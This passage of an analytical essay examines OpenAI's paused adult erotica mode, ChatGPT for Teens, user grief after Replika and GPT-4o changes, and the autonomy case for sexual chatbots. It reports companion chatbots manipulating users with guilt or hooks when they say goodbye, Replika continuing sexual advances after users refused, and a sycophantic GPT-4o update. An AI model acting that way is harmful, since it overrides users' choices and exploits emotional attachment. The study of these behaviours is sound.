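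Children could still have reached the adult mode through shared accounts. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. A child using a parent's verified account would face no further age check, even if everything about the conversation suggested a 14-year-old. OpenAI could have kept prediction running for people in the adult mode, but that would have somewhat reduced the privacy of adults who had already proved their age.

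Age checks would also have put off some adults, further reducing the investors' small upside. Someone who is happy to write a sexual story in private may not want to show a passport first. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days and OpenAI never sees it, but OpenAI would still have had a record that a particular account had asked for erotica.

Identity checks would mainly have addressed the concern about children. The council also feared dependence, which is a danger for verified adults too, as are compulsive use and the loss of human relationships. Knowing a user's age also would not have stopped the model from writing about incest, persuaded the employees who thought erotica did not belong at OpenAI, or reassured investors who worried about its reputation.

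Poor age checks therefore explain the missed December date well, but the indefinite hold only weakly. OpenAI's own reason for the hold was the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments, which identity checks do not address.

### Why the plan died in March

OpenAI heard the argument about attachment from its council in January but carried on with the adult mode. By late March, it was giving that argument as its reason for stopping. No new study of erotic chatbots seems to have persuaded it in the meantime, and the evidence it lacked in March had already been lacking in January.

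The company's business plans had changed more visibly. It was dropping consumer projects in favour of tools for work, and in the same week it closed Sora, which had nothing to do with erotic conversation or romantic attachment. Several lawsuits over users' deaths were pending, and OpenAI had just told investors that they were among the top risks to its business. Commercial priorities probably explain the timing best. Safety objections made the adult mode easy to cut, since hardly anyone inside the company is known to have argued for it after October.

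On a more generous reading, engineers may have needed those two months to find out how badly the models behaved, and executives may have gradually accepted a warning they had first dismissed, even without new data. The Financial Times also reported that people inside OpenAI had discussed scrapping the project, so choosing an indefinite hold instead may mean that someone there still wanted it.

The promised research would help decide between these readings. A company that really wanted to know how erotic chats affect adults would commission studies and publish the findings, including any that favoured a launch. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of such studies. Eight months is a short time for long-term research, so their absence is only weak evidence against OpenAI, but it becomes stronger evidence the longer it continues.

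### What teenagers and adults have now

OpenAI did deliver the part of the October bargain that concerned teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It automatically gives this version to people who state an age in that range and to people its software classifies as minors. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company wanted to "treat teens like teens" (Ortutay, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, 2026).

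The new version does much more than block sexual roleplay. The chatbot may not use terms of endearment or suggest that it is conscious, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people and families, said it also shouldn't call itself a friend (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*). The chatbot also reminds teenagers more often to take a break. OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, told Ortutay that her team had looked for cues that might lead teenagers to form a relationship with the model. These rules address the danger of attachment that the council had raised, but only for people under 18.

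The protections may not work as well as OpenAI hoped. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that guardrails were not working as promised. These findings matter for adults too, because any future adult mode would depend on OpenAI's ability to sort users by age and keep its promises to the younger group. The tests cast doubt on whether it can keep those promises.

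OpenAI has not announced a new date or a new policy on erotica. In September, A Crítica described the mode as postponed but not cancelled. OpenAI's most recent major statement about sexual content, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dates from 16 November and presents tools against child abuse material. In October, the attorneys general of eight US states had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. November would therefore have been an awkward time to bring erotica back.

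For now, adults can talk to ChatGPT about sexual health, sex education and relationships, but A Crítica reports that it may refuse explicit requests. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about several subjects, including sexual and romantic roleplay. Teenagers can't switch it off themselves, but adults can switch it on or off, which implies that ChatGPT allows adults some romantic roleplay. Switching it off only restores the ordinary limits, and no setting lifts the ban on explicit erotica.

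Adults who prove their age after the software mistakes them for minors therefore get back the ChatGPT they had before, which does not include the erotica that Altman promised.

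## What happens to users when a company changes their companion?

When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023, many of its customers were in relationships with their chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some ChatGPT users thought of as a friend or partner. Researchers have studied how people reacted to both changes, and their findings bear on what a company owes adults who have chosen to use its product for intimacy and want to continue.

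### Reddit posts before and after two updates

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared the two episodes in a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour. They collected 54,861 public posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), a language model classified each post's sentiment and emotion and flagged posts about losing a friend or partner, mental health, or wanting the old version back. Two authors checked 350 posts by hand.

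The share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38% and stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days. On the ChatGPT forum, the share rose from 20% to 33%, peaked immediately and then fell faster than Replika's, but it didn't return to its earlier level within the month. Replika users mostly expressed sadness, and ChatGPT users anger and surprise.

Some posts expressed the loss of an attachment, such as by saying that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, about 20% of these posts on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "suicide". These percentages apply only to posts about loss, not to all users.

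El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports that sadness rose by 2.67 standard deviations for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT, while signs of poor mental health rose by 1.72 and 0.63. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. But if the team compared daily figures, as it did in an earlier paper, these numbers measure how unusual the forum's daily figures became, not how badly a typical user felt.

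People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably heavier users than most and may have fewer friends offline, De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette. That alone can't explain the rise, because the team compared the same forums before and after, but a change in who was posting could explain some of it. The earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that daily posts about Replika quadrupled after the removal, from 93 to 374, so contented users may have written as much as before and been outnumbered.

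The size of the rise also depends on the method. The earlier paper studied the same removal with different classification software, and its figures work out to about 25% negative posts before and 38% after. That rise of 13 percentage points is about half the rise in the newer study. Both papers found that negativity increased after the removal. In the earlier paper, it did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and app updates in general are unlikely explanations.

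Reddit posts can't show how many users suffered, whether anyone became clinically ill, or what happened to people who left without posting. De Freitas expects average users to react in the same direction but less strongly, which is plausible but untested. The software used to label the posts also overcounts grief. When two co-authors read 100 posts it had labelled as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and only 40 of the 100 linked that sadness to the complete loss of the user's Replika.

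De Freitas said that people used the language of grief, not of customer complaints, but the earlier data contain plenty of both, and the same person could grieve for a companion and want a refund. After the removal, posts with mental health terms rose from 4 to 63, and posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

### Why a changed companion can seem like a different one

De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions by **identity discontinuity**, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on experiments, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit, about what people think makes someone the same person over time. People tend to see a change in morals or personality as more disruptive to identity than a change in memories. A Replika that kept its name, face and memories but rejected its user could therefore seem like somebody else.

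The team's surveys suggest that some users had a lot to lose. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. On all three measures, they rated their Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. They were an unusual group, since they felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands.

In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined each of seven things ceasing to exist. Luka's chief executive helped to post the survey on the company's official channels, so the respondents may have been especially loyal customers. On a scale of 0 to 100, they expected to mourn a pet most, at 75, followed by their Replika at 64. A favourite brand scored 47. But they expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika. They apparently distinguished between being disappointed by a product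 and mourning a companion.

The 2026 paper includes seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total. According to Infobae, the main survey used the same comparison and had the same result, with only the loss of a pet causing more grief.

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Average mourning was:

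- 8 when nothing had changed;
- 51 when the companion had turned cold;
- 39 when it had turned cold but users could go back.

Offering a way back to the earlier companion reduced the expected grief, but much of it remained. When the companion had not changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

Users can mourn a companion even when a change improves it. In a further experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion got better at understanding language, and 40 when the more capable companion could also talk to thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them.

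The experiments show how people expect to feel about an imaginary update. In the experiment about coldness, most participants saw their companion as a friend and did not pay for it, so they differed from Luka's subscribers. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey taken shortly after the real removal, in which users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This evidence is closer to the event, but it is only a correlation, and people who were already distressed may have been more likely to perceive such a change.

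Other psychologists doubt that "attachment" is the right word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can be meaningful, but concluded that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. This counts against De Freitas's theory that AI companions can work as attachment figures. It matters less for how users react when a companion changes, because people can grieve for something without being attached to it in the psychological sense.

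### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have expected much grief, since it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), but it restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Altman remarked in a post on "how much of an attachment some people have to specific AI models" (quoted in Ingram, *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*).

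*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model and 13% a dependence on it for work, with some posts expressing both. Most posts fit none of the study's ten categories.

Many protesters appealed to user autonomy. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent. Lai concludes that the loss of choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a protest about rights. But Lai's evidence shows only that posts about lost choice were also more likely to mention rights, which doesn't establish that one led to the other.

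The protest may also have been less political in Japanese than in English. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August. Stories of loss dominated the Japanese posts, while the English ones contained more anger, criticism and jokes.

Wu recounts that in September 2025, after OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could override a user's choice of model. It could switch models in the middle of a conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had a serious reason for this, because some users in such conversations might have been in crisis. But people who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional conversations could now lose it during them.

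On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. It also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

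The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because free users could not choose it and subscribers had to select it in place of the default. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

OpenAI's claim to have provided a replacement for GPT-4o also proved weak. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Anyone who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 had to move again.

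GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, and that the newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024. Technically skilled users could therefore still talk to a version of GPT-4o, but not the one they had been using in ChatGPT.

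### What a company owes its users

An adult's right to choose a chatbot as a companion doesn't oblige a company to run that chatbot forever, because Mill's principle protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to a service. A better argument for protecting users is that they rely on what the company has invited them to rely on. Luka offered to let subscribers "exchange vows" with their chatbot and sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99. A company that encourages people to arrange part of their lives around its product has some duty not to upset those arrangements carelessly. It may be free to change or withdraw the product and still owe users fair warning.

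Advance notice is easy for a company to give, and it lets users save their conversations, cancel before the next payment or find other support. Luka gave none before it removed erotic roleplay. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, and Infobae links this to the milder reaction among ChatGPT users. That link is uncertain, because users had heard about the new model but complained that the old one disappeared without warning. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for subscribers within about a day, which could equally explain why the anger faded. In 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice and promised always to be clear about what was changing and when.

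University of Surrey researchers recommend a more demanding step, which is to consult users before changing companion apps, according to Landes in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*. Consultation might have led Luka to offer the opt-in setting that some complainants wanted. But the most attached users are the most likely to respond, and they may be the people the company is most worried about. A company can take their views seriously and still decide against them.

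Many users want to keep the old version. De Freitas and colleagues suggest letting people go back to earlier models, which in their experiment reduced mourning by about a quarter. Luka did this for legacy users. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers whose work depends on an older model can turn on a few older models for a transition period, though GPT-4o is no longer one of them. Individual subscribers got about six more months with GPT-4o after it was first removed, but only because they had protested. Keeping old models running costs money, and their faults remain.

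If the company won't keep the old version, it could at least let users save their chats. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of a research paper, recommends readable chat exports and "sunset modes" that phase a companion out gradually. An export preserves the history of a relationship, but users who identify the companion with its personality may not feel that they have saved the companion. Lai describes a study of what happened when another companion app, Soulmate, closed. Some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service, while others thought it had died because they felt it was bound to the app. An export would mainly help those who tried to move their companion.

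Exports also matter because people have disclosed intimate information to their companions. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found that Replika users shared details of their mental health and sexual preferences with the app. Without an export, a user who leaves after an unwelcome update loses the record of these disclosures, which the company may still hold.

Refunds are easiest to justify when a company sold a particular feature. The legal review *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* notes that little law applies to an artificial companion if the company discloses what it is and it performs as promoted. After February 2023, Replika no longer performed as promoted in Luka's ads for "hot roleplay". Recent subscribers therefore had a good moral claim to a refund, and perhaps a legal one.

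### When the company thinks its product is harmful

A company may have good reasons to end something its users love. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in spring 2025, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff later publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model."

There is also some independent evidence that these relationships can do harm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Over that time, the relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing to people, but people grew more attached to them. This is worrying because people may go on wanting a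 companion they enjoy less and less.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before to a year after they first mentioned using the app. Their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. The researchers adjusted for other differences, but it is hard to rule out from posts alone that people turn to a companion app just as their lives are getting worse.

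De Freitas, by contrast, told Infobae that the harm comes from companies breaking the bond abruptly, not from the bond itself. His team's data support the claim about abrupt breaks better than the claim about the bond, because the study compared people before and after an update, not people with and without companions. Both kinds of harm may be real, since a relationship could slowly make someone lonelier and its sudden end could still hurt them badly.

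If so, a company that worries about its product should stop offering it to new users and let existing users leave gradually. Luka's rule of March 2023 had roughly this effect. A more immediate danger would justify a faster change. If a chatbot encourages suicide, for example, its maker shouldn't wait two weeks to stop that.

Respect for autonomy also requires a company to tell users why it is worried. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it wrote about usage, better replacements and focus, but did not mention emotional reliance or any other danger. If safety was part of the reason, users had no chance to consider that concern and perhaps agree with it. If safety wasn't a reason, OpenAI can't use the model's dangers to justify overriding their choice.

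### Freedom to start and freedom to keep

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was making progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults, "grounded in the principle of treating adults like adults". It thus used adult choice to support a product nobody had used yet while removing a model that some adults chose every day. It conceded that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users", but presented it as something to adjust to, not as a limit on their freedom.

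Altman had made the same distinction in practice. In autumn 2025 he said adults should have access to flirtation and erotica if they asked for it. OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. Those are reasons to satisfy customers, and they don't imply that anyone was entitled to the model.

Being free to choose what to talk about isn't quite the same as being free to keep a particular model. A ban on erotica rules out a whole kind of conversation, whereas people who lost GPT-4o could still have warm conversations with its successors, and OpenAI had given them more control over tone. For someone who regards the model as a particular individual, being offered a successor is like being told to make a new friend. But a company can believe adults should decide what to talk about without believing it must preserve every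 model they have talked to.

The contrast also doesn't describe Luka well, because the company rarely cited autonomy as a reason. When it restored legacy users' partners, it treated an existing relationship as a stronger reason for access than a new user's wish to start one, the reverse of OpenAI's emphasis.

The record therefore supports the asymmetry in what OpenAI said between September 2025 and February 2026, but only partly in what it did. The company kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for six months after the first protest, and it shelved the erotica it had promised, partly for business reasons similar to those it gave for retiring GPT-4o.

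## When does an adult's choice justify offering sexual or romantic chat?

Altman's slogan about treating adults like adults and his comparison with R-rated films leave out most of the steps between an adult's wish for sexual chat and a company's decision to provide it. A fuller version of the argument runs:

1. Competent adults are entitled to decide about their own private sexual expression, including what they read, write and imagine.
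2. A sexual conversation with a chatbot is fiction, and it is lawful.
3. It harms nobody, except possibly the adult who chooses it.
4. Refusing adults something that harms nobody else is paternalism, and it overrides a choice that is theirs to make.

The conclusion is that a company that respects autonomy should offer these conversations to adults who want them. The first three premises hold for most users, but the fourth is much weaker. The argument also rests on the assumption that the product doesn't influence the choice the company is supposed to respect.

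### Competence, fiction and other people

The first premise also covers lonely adults. This matters because *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* cites research in which loneliness, anxiety about close relationships and weak social support predicted interest in companion chatbots. The premise excludes minors, but their use of chatbots is a large practical problem. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which recorded young people's keystrokes, found that sexual and romantic roleplay was among their most common uses of chatbots.

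The second premise is true of the story but not quite of the exchange, because a real person receives the messages and reacts to them. Many users value the chat because it is fictional. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the roleplay service Character.AI, quotes a user who replays situations that once triggered mental health episodes, because nobody can get hurt there. Other users stop treating the chat as fiction. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romance with an AI as young adults. Four of them made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Someone who believes that is not simply choosing to take part in a story. The chat's lawfulness depends on effective filters, which OpenAI's engineers struggled to build.

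Partners are the third parties with the most obvious complaint. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The survey appears to be *Secret Soulmates*, by Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that 69% did not want their partner to learn the full extent of their use. The survey also linked AI romance to less stable relationships, but Willoughby says in Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* that people in poor relationships may be the ones who seek out chatbots. Either way, a user who deceives a partner wrongs them, but that does not clearly oblige the company to prevent it, since few people think a hotel has to prevent affairs.

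A vaguer worry is that compliant chatbots teach people to expect the same compliance from lovers. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that a passive partner could make it harder to negotiate with people who have wishes of their own, and notes that about 75% of Replika's users are men. This is a prediction, and users' own accounts are mixed. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants learned to communicate better and became more willing to wait for a partner who would treat them well, while others lost interest in human partners. In *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI boyfriends, one woman says the relationship taught her that women needn't always sacrifice themselves for men's happiness. Such uncertain effects are a weak reason to restrict anyone, so the third premise mostly holds.

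### Permitting a use and promoting it

A duty not to interfere with adults doesn't require a company to make any particular product, just as it doesn't require a bookshop to stock any particular book. The 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study used 14 different services, so if one company declines to offer sexual chat, adults who want it can find it elsewhere. But if a single company controlled nearly every chatbot, or if several companies agreed to refuse, their refusal would work much like a ban.

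The argument from autonomy also treats "offering" as one act, when it can mean at least four:

- **Permitting** sexual chat means not blocking adults who steer a conversation that way. By Kuyda's account, Luka did this around 2018.
- **Designing** for it means building features such as Replika's "spicy selfies", and deciding who makes the first move and how the chatbot reacts when the user wants to leave.
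- **Advertising** it means trying to create the wish in people who may not have had it.
- **Profiting** from it means charging for it, or earning more the longer it lasts.

Respect for autonomy best supports permitting sexual or romantic chat, since the company only has to accept a wish the user already has. It gives much less support to designing a product for such chat, because the company then makes choices on the user's behalf. It hardly justifies advertising the chat, because the company can't cite a user's wish as its reason for running an ad if the ad produced that wish. Profit is not objectionable in itself, but it gives the company an interest in keeping users longer, whether or not they are later glad they stayed.

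A general assistant such as ChatGPT is a harder case. The model could write a sex scene, but OpenAI trains it not to, which looks more like blocking a feature than declining to build one. Lifting the ban would still involve design work, since the company had to retrain its models.

A company therefore needs some further reason to offer sexual chat, such as evidence that it does users good. It can also give itself one by adopting users' autonomy as an aim, as OpenAI did in its Model Spec, though it may then weigh that aim against others. Without such a reason, a company that never offers sexual chat violates nobody's autonomy. (Taking it away from people who have come to rely on it is another matter, as the grief after Replika's update showed.)

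### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The main objection to the autonomy argument is that the product shapes the user's choice. If an app creates a desire and then satisfies it, the user's consent is poor evidence of what they want. Some of the best evidence for this objection concerns what happens when a user tries to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had GPT-4o pose as a user 200 times, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. No human users took part, although the researchers call these "real farewells" in their abstract. Two people judged whether the chatbot's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character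 physically holding them back.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. After a neutral farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When the reply described the character grabbing the user's arm, they sent 1.6 messages.

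Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself after it said it feared being left alone.

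These effects are small in absolute terms. Participants stayed an extra minute and a half, and they were paid volunteers rather than people in love with a chatbot. Some of the replies in the audit may also have been in character. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that only 5% of popular Character.AI bots were described as having a non-intimate relationship with the user. Someone who picks a possessive mafia boss may want him to object when they leave. The researchers also couldn't tell whether companies had written these tactics deliberately or the models had learned them in training.

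Still, saying goodbye is about as clear a choice as a user can make, and the apps often discouraged users from leaving. Competition may not correct this. In a final experiment with 1,137 people, the guilt-inducing and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, did not.

None of this was specifically about sex, though one of the paper's examples of a curiosity hook is a chatbot offering to show the user a selfie. Replika used sexual selfies in much the same way to sell subscriptions.

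### What Replika did when users said no

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied what happened to people who did not want sexual messages from Replika. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023, and kept the 35,105 that were negative and neither very short nor very long. They used a language model to find 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, then checked these by hand, removed 240 and sorted the remaining 800 by what had happened.

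In 22.1% of the 800 reviews, users said that the chatbot had persisted after they objected. One had told it "no" several times. Another 13.2% complained of unwanted photo exchanges, and 11.6% described the chatbot starting a sexual conversation and then asking them to pay to continue. In 10.6%, the safety controls had failed. Users downvoted sexual messages, told the chatbot to stop or set it to be a friend, but it carried on. One user had chosen "brother" to prevent flirting, but it still flirted. Even some people who had paid for a romantic partner found the chatbot far more sexual than they wanted.

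The 800 complaints are about 2% of the negative reviews, and they peaked in December 2022 at just under 3% of the month's reviews. These figures don't measure how common the behaviour was, since most people who dislike a message never write a review. The researchers checked by hand only the reviews the model had flagged, so they may have missed others. They also couldn't read the conversations, and some reviewers plainly misunderstood what was happening, such as those who believed Replika's staff were typing the messages. But hundreds of people independently described unwanted advances, and many of those who gave details said refusing hadn't helped.

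These users' decision not to have sexual chat with this chatbot was a choice about their own sexual expression, and the product overrode it. Discussions of autonomy in this area usually concern the opposite problem, companies that forbid too much. But if the first premise entitles an adult to erotic roleplay, it protects an adult's refusal at least as strongly.

The complaints fell sharply after Luka removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Before then, according to Namvarpour and colleagues, a crude keyword filter reserved sexual topics for subscribers, and one user complained of being unable to mention a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual". Free users could therefore receive sexual messages they hadn't asked for but be unable to raise a sexual subject they needed to talk about.

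### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot could respect a user's every "yes" and "no" and still gradually leave them worse off or less able to stop using it. Several randomised trials are relevant to this risk.

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of use, the relief returned each day but did not build up. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found that using Replika had no overall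 effect on their social lives.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The effects of the randomised topics don't fit the usual fears very well. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

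The strongest evidence of dependence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that people grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots while enjoying them less. The researchers directly adjusted the chatbot's internal workings to vary its warmth from cold and formal to intensely personal. After a month, the warmer versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health, but people were sadder to part from them, by about 6 points out of 100.

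Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some of these people had used the cold chatbots, so warmth did not cause all of these cases. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, as they would be in a romance, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

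That pattern only loosely resembles a smoker's addiction. The researchers inferred "wanting" from how sad participants said they were when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they knew they were about to lose access. People can be sorry to lose a daily routine even if it bores them a little.

Studies of existing users cover longer periods but provide weaker evidence about causes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot. The survey also provides some evidence that users can leave. About a quarter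 of those who replied had stopped using Character.AI, and people who had used it mainly for companionship were no less likely to stop than others.

These results justify telling adults about a modest risk of dependence, but they are far from showing that most users of companion chatbots can't choose for themselves.

### What researchers know about sexual use

None of these trials was designed to test sexual conversation. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* reported that no reliable source had yet described how or why people sext with AI, or how it affects them. Most of the evidence since then comes from surveys and users' own accounts.

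Futurism reports that Brigham Young University researchers surveyed 2,989 Americans and found that nearly one in five, and a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, had used a chatbot that simulates romance. Dolan (2025), in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, reports that people who used romantic and sexual AI more were more depressed and less satisfied with life, but this finding groups several technologies together. *Artificial Connections*, a summary of the same study by the campaign group Culture Reframed, links romantic and sexual chat to depressive symptoms and mentions lower life satisfaction only for AI pornography. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the chat made people depressed or depressed people sought it out.

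Even the number of users is uncertain. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social or emotional purposes in the past six months, and 9% of that group had used it for romantic chat. That is about 2.4% of online adults, far below the Brigham Young survey's one in five. That survey asked whether people had ever tried it, which must explain some of the gap. Neither figure measures how many of the conversations were sexual.

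Some people seem to use sexual chatbots compulsively. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on posts by people who describe themselves as hooked. They blame easy access and the ability to get exactly the content they want. The paper doesn't treat sexual use as a separate type of addiction, and posts like these can't show how common the problem is. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants also compared their AI romance to a drug they couldn't quit.

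Nobody has measured whether sexual chat strengthens users' attachment to a chatbot, as OpenAI's advisers feared it would. A company that holds back an erotic chatbot for lack of evidence is right that the evidence is thin, and the same lack of evidence makes it hard for a company to claim that its erotic chatbot is safe.

### Novels, gambling and the vulnerable minority

Defenders of sexual chat can answer that everything shapes desire. Romance novels and pornography, for example, also teach people what to want from a lover. If outside influence were enough to make a choice inauthentic, no choice would be authentic. This answers the general claim that a chatbot can't satisfy a real preference because it helped to form it. It is a weaker answer to the objection about farewell tactics, because a novel can't respond with a plea to stay when its reader is about to close it.

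Gambling is a closer comparison, because a casino also profits when people stay longer than they meant to. But the comparison doesn't support offering sexual or romantic chat without limits, since many countries that let adults gamble also restrict how casinos advertise and let gamblers ban themselves from casinos.

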